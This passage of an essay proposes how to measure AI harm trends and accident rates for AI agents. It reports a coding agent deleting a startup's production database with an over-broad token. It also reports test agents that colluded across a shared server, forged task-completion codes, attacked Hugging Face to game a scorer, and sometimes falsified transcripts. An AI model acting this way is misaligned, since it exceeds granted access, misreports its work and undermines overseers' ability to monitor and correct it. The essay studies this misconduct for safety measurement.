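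Researchers then estimate harm and exposure separately, using the best available of four tiers of evidence. The first tier is an authoritative source that measures the quantity directly. The second combines partial sources, such as surveys and company statistics, and the third is a range suggested by experts. If the experts cannot agree, or their range covers more than a factor of 100, the researchers give no estimate. The weaker estimate determines the confidence in the result. Incident databases give only a minimum for the harm.

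Finally, the two trends place the question in one of four categories.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising | Rising | Urgent attention |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling | Close monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising | Targeted measures |
| Receding | Falling | Falling | Continue as before |

If the data cannot establish both directions, the question is "unclassifiable". The categories depend on the signs of g and d but not on which is larger, so "mitigating" covers both rising and falling totals. World air travel would have been "mitigating" both while yearly deaths held steady and after they began to fall. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this and advise reading a category alongside the estimates behind it.

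They also apply the method to self-driving cars. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the industry's estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. They give this a "mitigating" weight of 91 per cent, which is too confident. They treat the crash counts as highly reliable, even though the reporting rules changed during 2025. They also estimate the industry's mileage partly by assuming that Waymo's share of miles equals its share of crash reports, which would be true only if its cars crashed as often per mile as other companies' cars. Still, the new rules would have had to remove roughly 70 per cent of reports after mid-June to explain the whole fall, so some of it was probably real.

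### Chatbots and self-harm

No public source counts these conversations, so Mengesha and colleagues based their estimate on figures for OpenAI's ChatGPT. They scaled up its number of American users using its share of web traffic, and estimated that weekly users of all chatbots in the United States grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. OpenAI had reported that about 0.15 per cent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Mengesha and colleagues applied this percentage to the whole period, which gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

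OpenAI had also published test results for successive models on difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. From these, the researchers estimated that 60 per cent of responses were undesirable until July 2025, 20 per cent in August and September, and 8 per cent from October. These rates imply about 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Yearly change |
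|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed conversations | 4 million | 12 million | g = 110% |
| Harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | +51% |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | d = 59% |

Harm per exposure fell by nearly half, while total harm rose by two-thirds. The classification was "mitigating", which had a weight of 58.6 per cent, compared with 31.6 per cent for "unclassifiable" and 9.8 per cent for "escalating".

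This weight is lower than the probability that harm per exposure fell. The researchers assumed that each harm estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. Their formulas then give about an 82 per cent chance that harm per exposure fell and a 14 per cent chance that it rose. They subtracted the second figure from the first to measure confidence in the direction, which came to about 69 per cent, and divided that between the categories in proportion. "Mitigating" gets 86 per cent of it, or about 59 per cent overall. The factors of two and 1.5 are rough guesses, so the figure of 58.6 is not accurate to a decimal place.

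The calculation also treats errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the researchers obtained the harm by multiplying the exposure by the undesirable share. An error in the number of users would change both estimates by the same proportion and leave the undesirable share unchanged. The direction of the trend therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's test results.

Extending those results to every chatbot is the most doubtful step. OpenAI's share of users was falling, and Google had published no comparable figures for Gemini, the second-largest chatbot. If other companies had 40 per cent of users and their chatbots' rate of undesirable responses stayed at 60 per cent all year, there would have been about 5.4 million harmful conversations in 2025. The classification would stay the same, but the harmful share would have fallen by about a quarter instead of nearly half.

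Other services may also differ in how often users bring up suicide. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, have far fewer users than ChatGPT but are popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the well-known suicide cases. If a disproportionate number of conversations about suicide take place on companion chatbots, an average based on ChatGPT could miss a growing problem among the people at greatest risk.

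The totals of 2.4 and 4 million are even less reliable than the trend, because OpenAI's tests used challenging conversations and chatbots probably do better in ordinary ones. OpenAI also didn't publish results for models older than GPT-4o, or a percentage of at-risk users for 2024, so the researchers used later figures instead. If the true proportion of at-risk users changed between the two years, the estimates of both g and the growth in harm are wrong.

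The assumptions also imply a fall in late 2025 that yearly totals hide. Harmful conversations would have peaked at roughly 600,000 in July and dropped to about 125,000 in December, slightly fewer than in January 2024, when chatbots had a seventh as many users. All the estimated improvement came from two model changes within three months. Mengesha and colleagues warn that their method cannot detect a rise and reversal within a period. Here, monthly estimates would have given a much more hopeful picture, if OpenAI's tests reflect real conversations.

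### Where the method gives no answer

Mengesha and colleagues abstained on three of the five questions they examined. One was about wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition, for which they had a handful of documented cases but no count of police searches. The other two were about crime, where exposure is especially hard to measure because attackers don't disclose their attempts and many failed ones leave no record.

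For AI-assisted cyberattacks on large financial firms, one set of industry reports showed data breaches falling from 117 to 50 in a year, while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The fall among large firms was probably due to changes in who contributed data, and the number of attacks was unknown. For investment scams that use faked video or voices, complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose from about 48,000 to 73,000. The researchers thought attempted scams had probably risen faster, which would mean people were getting better at spotting them. But the researchers had no reliable count of attempts, so they left the question unclassified.

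## What an accident rate for AI agents would require

A company that wanted to publish an accident rate for its AI agents would first have to decide what counts as an accident and which measure of use to divide by. Neither question has an agreed answer. Agents also pose two problems that railways and airlines rarely had. An agent can conceal what it has done, and thousands of copies of one model can make the same mistake at once.

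### Defining an accident

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines an incident as an event involving the use of an agent that directly or indirectly causes harm. It also quotes the OECD's definition, which covers injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly have led to such harm.

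An accident rate needs a narrower definition. It should cover only harm that the person running the agent did not intend, since otherwise a criminal's successful fraud would count as an accident. It also needs a minimum level of harm, or it would include every programming error that somebody corrects a minute later.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, uses a different definition. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It grades each case on overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and on deception. Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight people would have needed to catch or stop the agent. An agent in the lowest tier stays within its task, one in a higher tier subverts routine security or monitoring, and one in the top tier resists an active investigation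 or an attempt to shut it down. Twenty-five of the cases involved both overreach and deception.

These grades show how hard an agent would be to control, but not how much damage it did. An agent that faked a test result could score high on deception without hurting anybody, while an honest mistake that wiped a hospital's records would not be on the list at all. An accident record therefore needs a separate scale for harm, which could look like this:

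| Level | Harm |
|---|---|
| 0 | None, but the same actions could easily have caused some |
| 1 | Damage that the victim can undo within a day |
| 2 | Longer disruption, or permanent loss, for one organisation or a few people |
| 3 | Serious injury, or serious loss for many organisations or people |
| 4 | Deaths, or a long failure of critical infrastructure |

Level 0 is a hazard, which belongs in the record but not in the accident rate.

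### A deleted database

In April 2026 a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, deleted the main database of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives the account of Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database. While working on an unrelated problem, the agent found an access token, a kind of password for software, on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the customer's account. The agent used it to send Railway a delete command, which took effect immediately. A customer who deleted the same data through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to undo it.

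This is clearly one accident, but its apparent severity changed as more information came out. The founder said the command had also wiped the backups, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Abdelwahab explains that the backups only appeared to be gone, and that Railway later recovered all the data. The entry in the OECD's monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), still lists significant data loss and a 30-hour outage. The outage alone puts the accident at level 2. If Railway had restored the data within a few hours, the same command would have been a level 1 accident, so the record keeper should regrade each case once the facts are settled.

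It is less clear whether METR's definition covers the deletion. Abdelwahab thinks the agent considered it a reasonable step towards fixing the problem. If so, the agent may not have knowingly gone beyond its task. To find out, an investigator would need the three kinds of information that Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping. Activity logs, including the model's written reasoning, could show whether the agent knew the data was in use. System documentation would show what instructions Cursor had given the model. Information about the tools would show that the token had wide access and that there was no undo. Public databases seldom have any of this information, because contributions are voluntary and the material is often sensitive.

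The delete command was also dangerous when people used it. On 13 April, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), used the same command on the wrong storage volume and lost a company's live data. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the PocketOS deletion to eleven days later. *Postgress volume lost*, the customer's account, does not mention an AI agent. An accident rate for agents would therefore be more informative alongside a rate for people, as with self-driving cars. Railway receives commands from both, but Abdelwahab says its system treated the agent's command like any other. Railway could calculate the two rates only if agents identified themselves.

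### One accident or 700

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began ExploitGym, a test of its agents' hacking skills, and launched tens of thousands of agents in environments that it had intended to isolate from one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that faults in the test gave some agents impossible tasks. Many of these agents looked for ways to cheat, noticed that they shared a server from which they could install software, and began leaving messages for one another there. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They seem to have been looking for clues about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

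The attack by the 700 agents should count as one accident, because they attacked the same target as part of the same project. METR found that the group reached milestones that no agent could have reached alone. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. The Hartford insurance company once counted 36 boilers that exploded together as 36 explosions. If each agent were counted separately in the same way, a year with 100 other accidents would have a total of 800 instead of 101. If the following year had 100 accidents, the total would seem to have fallen by 88 per cent.

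The record should still include the number of agents. About 58 per cent of the agents that used the message board joined the attack, but no more than a few per cent of all the agents in the test did. For developers, the first figure is more useful for learning how agents behave once they can communicate, and the second for learning how often a test goes wrong in this way.

If 700 copies of a model had each deleted a different company's database without communicating, there would instead have been 700 accidents with one shared cause. Both cases can be covered by counting one accident for each connected chain of actions that ends in harm. Each accident's record should then include how many agents took part, how many victims there were, and whether other accidents had the same cause.

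The break-in also happened during a test, so a rate that counts it would have to divide by use in tests as well as use by customers.

METR's investigation shows how hard it can be to establish the facts even with good access. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to AI models and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. Some of the evidence was also false, because in about 7 per cent of the transcripts METR evaluated, the agent had in places made it look as though it had run a different command, though only on a small scale. Ezell and colleagues are right to ask companies to keep logs, but companies also need to record agents' actions somewhere the agents cannot alter the record.

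### Five possible denominators

The most detailed public figures on the use of agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' software had made through the company's public interface. A tool call is a single action, such as running a command or sending an email. The paper used a Claude model to classify the calls and estimated that 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard and that 0.8 per cent of the actions were irreversible. But Anthropic could not tell how many tasks the calls belonged to, because it has no reliable way to link separate requests from a customer's agent.

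Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. A later study sampled about 400,000 of these sessions, from about 235,000 people. Samples like these show what proportion of use is risky, but calculating an accident rate also requires the total amount of use.

Totals are easier to find for tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) reports that Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second, and quotes an estimate of 40 quadrillion a quarter for all providers. These totals include chatbots and search summaries as well as agents.

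| Unit | Who can count it | What is public | Effect of longer tasks on the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Maker of the agent product | Samples of Claude Code sessions | Rises, because each task has more chances to go wrong |
| Tool call | Model provider | Anthropic's sample | Falls if most of the extra calls are harmless |
| Agent-hour | Maker of the agent product | Lengths of Claude Code turns, forecasts of capacity | Depends on how fast the agent works |
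| Token | Model provider | Google's total, an estimate for all providers | Usually falls, because the agent rereads a longer history |
| Irreversible action | Owner of the affected system | Anthropic's estimate of 0.8 per cent of calls | Changes little unless longer tasks carry more such actions |

An average task length can hide growth in the longest tasks. In Claude Code, a turn is the time the agent works before it stops. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds, but over about three months the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. If accidents happen mostly in the longest turns, the number of turns is a poor measure of exposure.

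Measuring accidents per agent-hour gives long tasks more weight, but it makes the rate depend on the agent's speed. Anthropic offers a version of one model that writes its output 2.5 times as fast. If an agent using it finished the same work in 40 per cent of the time with the same number of accidents, its rate per hour would be 2.5 times as high. It is also unclear what counts as one agent. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) counts each continuously running session as an agent, but a session can start several subagents that work at the same time.

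Tokens are a worse unit because reading a longer history does not increase the danger proportionally. In one of Epoch AI's assumed patterns of use, an agent on a long task may read 128,000 tokens to write 1,000.

Irreversible actions are closest to the danger, as take-offs and landings are for aircraft. Counting them still misses some harms, such as leaks of private information that an agent was only supposed to read. A safeguard can also remove actions from the denominator. Suppose a hosting company receives 1,000 irreversible commands a year, of which 10 cause accidents. It then adds an undo to 600 of them, which prevents six accidents. The remaining 400 cause four, so the rate is still 1 per cent even though accidents have fallen by 60 per cent. The company could avoid this by counting every command on a fixed list of dangerous ones, such as deletions and payments, whether or not it has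 an undo.

Reporting accidents both per task and per dangerous command would be sensible. The rate per task measures the risk to a customer who gives the agent a job, and the rate per dangerous command measures how well the agent handles its most dangerous actions.

### When two denominators disagree

In this invented example, customers give an agent twice as many tasks in the second year, and each task takes three times as many tool calls.

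| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1 million | 2 million |
| Tool calls per task | 20 | 60 |
| Tool calls | 20 million | 120 million |
| Accidents | 100 | 300 |
| Accidents per million tasks | 100 | 150 |
| Accidents per million tool calls | 5 | 2.5 |

The accident rate rose by half per task but fell by half per tool call. In the terms used for railways and airlines, d is −0.41 per task and 0.69 per call, while the growth rate g is 0.69 per task and 1.79 per call. Both measures give a g − d of 1.10, the natural logarithm of the threefold growth in accidents.

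Both rates are correct. Handing over one task has become riskier, but each task may also involve three times as much work. If so, the customer has fewer accidents per unit of work. Dividing accidents by the hours a person would have needed for the same tasks would measure this directly and allow a comparison with human workers. METR already estimates the difficulty of test tasks in this way.

Estimates of AI growth already differ enough that the accident rate could fall by one measure and rise by another. Epoch AI found that the number of tokens processed was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run a model of fixed size was growing 3.4-fold. If agent accidents grew fivefold over the same year, their rate would halve per token but rise by 47 per cent per unit of capacity.

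### The rates published so far

Nobody appears to have published a rate of accidents or misbehaviour per task or tool call in ordinary use. The nearest figure comes from METR's tests. The newsletter article *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* reports that 16 per cent of successful runs on the hardest tasks involved cheating. This rate can't be applied to ordinary use, where most tasks are much easier. It also leaves out failed attempts to cheat, and cheating on a test is usually a hazard rather than an accident.

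No one can calculate a rate from METR's list of 44 incidents either. METR found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests but listed only the most interesting, and 18 of the incidents come from those tests. Another 21 come from documents that Anthropic published with its models, and 13 of those involve one model, Mythos Preview. A company that publishes more about its models' failures will have more incidents on such a list, even if its models are no worse.

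Users often stop an agent to correct it, but counting interruptions is probably a poor substitute for counting accidents, because the count also depends on how users supervise the agent. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code interrupted it in 5 per cent of turns, and experienced users in about 9 per cent. The experienced users also let the agent work without approving each action in more than 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for new users. They probably interrupted more because they had not already checked each step, not because the agent behaved worse for them.

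A company could estimate a real accident rate if it recorded enough agent use. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one irreversible action in a million causes an accident, it would need to record three million such actions without one, by the rule of three. If 0.8 per cent of tool calls are irreversible, that is about 375 million tool calls. The company would also have to be sure that it had noticed any accident.

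### Knowing how many accidents go unnoticed

None of the agents on METR's list took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed much more severe incidents or kept them private.

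Ordinary accidents can also go unnoticed. In *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, a post on Railway's support forum, johanstivenrengifo describes asking an agent to look into a connection error. The agent deleted the database and the disk that held about 400 megabytes of backups. Nobody replied to the post. The PocketOS deletion became news because its founder wrote a long and widely read account of it. An accident database that relies on news stories would include the PocketOS deletion but probably not the one described in the forum post.

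A company can estimate its reporting share by comparing two separate lists, as Farr did with the death registers and the railways' returns. Suppose monitoring software finds 60 accidents, customers report 40, and 24 are on both lists. The software caught 24 of the 40 accidents that customers reported, or 60 per cent. If it caught the same share of all accidents, there were 100 in total. The two lists together have 76, so the reporting share is 76 per cent. The estimate assumes that being missing from one list doesn't make an accident more likely to be missing from the other. A well-concealed accident would probably be missing from both, so the true total could be higher than 100. Companies can also stage harmless incidents and see how many their monitoring detects.

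### Permissions and model versions

A shift towards riskier use can distort the average rate, as it did for the world's airlines. Suppose agents have one accident per million tool calls when a person approves each action and five per million when nobody does. If the share of unapproved calls rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the average rises by 44 per cent, from 1.8 to 2.6 per million, though neither rate has changed. Such a shift is plausible, since Anthropic's users gave its agent more freedom as they gained experience.

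Companies should therefore publish separate accident rates for agents with different permissions. The most important distinctions are whether the agent can delete or send things, how much of the customer's system it can reach, and whether a person has to approve its actions. The agent at PocketOS had a token for the company's whole account at the cloud host Railway, although Railway also offered tokens limited to one project.

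Each model version also needs its own rate, because a new version may fail in different ways, and this makes precise estimates harder. If customers use two versions equally and the newer one has half the accident rate, a company would need about 24 accidents with the old version and 12 with the new one just to have a 50% chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. A careful company might replace a version before that many accidents happen. It could then pool versions it has good reason to consider similar, or use data on less serious accidents, as long as it doesn't treat that data as a measure of the risk of disasters.

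### Copies that fail together

Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation. If 1,000 companies each run one copy of an agent, and each copy has a 1 per cent chance per year of deleting its company's data, there will be an average of 10 deletions a year. If the failures are independent, the yearly total will almost always be between 3 and 20. If all the copies share a fault that the same software update would trigger, there will be no deletions in most years and 1,000 in about one year in 100. A few years with few deletions would therefore be good evidence of a low average rate only if the failures are independent.

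The Hugging Face break-in had several shared causes. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, they used the same server, and some had identical tasks and formed teams with what they called their "exact duplicates". The test also involved more than one model, so separating the figures by model would not have removed the problem. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to establish which models were involved in an incident, the conditions in which it occurred and which safeguards were active. That information would help them identify which accidents shared a cause.

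Shared causes also make an accident rate less precise, just as the death rate from train accidents is less precise because one accident can kill many people. If 12 faults caused 25 accidents each, the rate's 95 per cent margin of error would be about 57 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if all 300 accidents were independent.

### What the law requires

Mengesha and colleagues summarise the laws that require companies to report AI incidents.

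| Law | Who must report | What they must report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems | Serious incidents, to national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents, to the EU AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
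| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |

As described, none of these duties includes reporting how much people use the systems. The laws also do not require the authorities to publish the reports, or European authorities to combine reports sent to different bodies. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction had a law requiring reports of AI incidents.

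The EU's rules come closest to requiring data on exposure. Article 72 of the AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models call for providers to collect and analyse data about their systems after release. That data could include how much the systems are used, but neither document specifies a method of analysis. A regulator could therefore receive every report the law requires and still be unable to calculate an accident rate.

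The laws also focus on the rarest events. The PocketOS deletion would probably not have qualified under any of them, since a coding agent for a car rental startup is unlikely to count as high-risk and the damage was far from catastrophic. The Hugging Face break-in looks much more like the security breaches and losses of control that the American laws cover. It makes sense to report the worst events first, but a rate based only on them would take many years to measure, and the more common accidents that could show a trend would go unrecorded.

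Companies may object that their usage figures are commercially sensitive. OpenAI removed some quantitative details from METR's report on the break-in to protect its intellectual property. A regulator could instead ask for an index, with use in the first year set to 100. Both g and d depend only on ratios between years, so an index would show the trend without disclosing the totals.

### How fast the rate would have to fall

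Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* estimates how much more work the world's AI chips could do for agents in mid-2026 than a year earlier. If the use of agents grew as much, g would be ln(4.6), or 153 per cent a year. To keep the number of accidents constant, the accident rate would have to fall by 1 − 1/4.6, or 78 per cent, in a year, which means halving every five and a half months. For total harm to stay constant too, severity could not rise.

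If the accident rate fell by 7 per cent, similar to the long-run pace for airlines, there would be 4.3 times as many accidents after a year. The fastest fall in the historical comparison, for steamboats after 1852, would leave 3.8 times as many. Even the recent fall in Waymo's airbag crashes, a very uncertain estimate, would leave about 2.5 times as many.

Li's estimate is based on chip sales and performance and does not measure use. Some of the capacity may be idle or running chatbots. The table shows how much the result depends on which growth estimate is most accurate.

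| Measure | Growth in a year | Fall in rate needed for constant accidents | Accidents after a year if the rate falls 7 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing capacity | 2.6-fold | 62% | 2.4 times |
| Capacity to run a model of fixed size | 3.4-fold | 71% | 3.2 times |
| Capacity to run agents | 4.6-fold | 78% | 4.3 times |
| Tokens processed | 10-fold | 90% | 9.3 times |

In every row, the required fall in the accident rate is far beyond the historical record. Growth this fast can't continue indefinitely, but it could last long enough to matter. Li and Bye calculate that the hardware produced from 2025 to 2027 could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents based on today's best models. At one accident per million agent-hours, 100 million agents working continuously would have about 876,000 accidents a year.

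### Whether fixes can keep up

The best reason to expect accident rates to fall much faster than in the past is that software is easier to replace than brakes or boilers. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway made every delete command sent to its system reversible for 48 hours. This immediately protected all its customers from their own mistakes as well as agents' mistakes. Model developers can likewise replace a faulty model for all their customers at once, and two such changes produced the large estimated improvement in chatbots' responses about suicide.

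However, companies don't always make fixes as soon as they technically could. When the customer lost data to the same command on 13 April, a Railway employee replied that the company's documentation described the deletion as permanent. Railway already had an undo on its website, but added it to the command only after the second accident attracted wide attention. Abdelwahab also acknowledges that customers could still choose a token with too much access, and says the company will look at this again. Railway's changes also don't protect customers of other hosting companies.

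Fast updates can also spread a fault as quickly as a fix. Ezell and colleagues cite an April 2025 update that made one of OpenAI's models too flattering. OpenAI thought the problem might have come from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone.

More capable agents can also have accidents that were not possible before. People deleted the wrong database long before there were AI agents, so engineers knew that an undo would help. The July break-in was much less familiar. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents worked out how to produce the secret codes meant to prove they had completed their tasks. They then organised hundreds of participants, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. OpenAI had designed the test assuming that the agents could not communicate, and a safeguard that works for one isolated agent may not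 work for hundreds that cooperate.

People are also likely to give agents more dangerous work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and mistakes in code are comparatively easy to find and reverse. Anthropic expects agents to spread into higher-stakes areas, and it expects uses that combine high risk with high autonomy to become more common.

The argument about software is convincing for accidents that engineers understand and have a reason to prevent. The rate of these accidents could fall by 78 per cent in a year, though no transport system has come close to that. New kinds of accident have no earlier rate to compare with, so it is much harder to say anything about them. A company should therefore publish the rate for familiar kinds separately and list new kinds as they appear. If use grew 4.6-fold and the rate for familiar kinds fell by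 78 per cent, the number of familiar accidents would stay about the same, and any new kind would add to the total.
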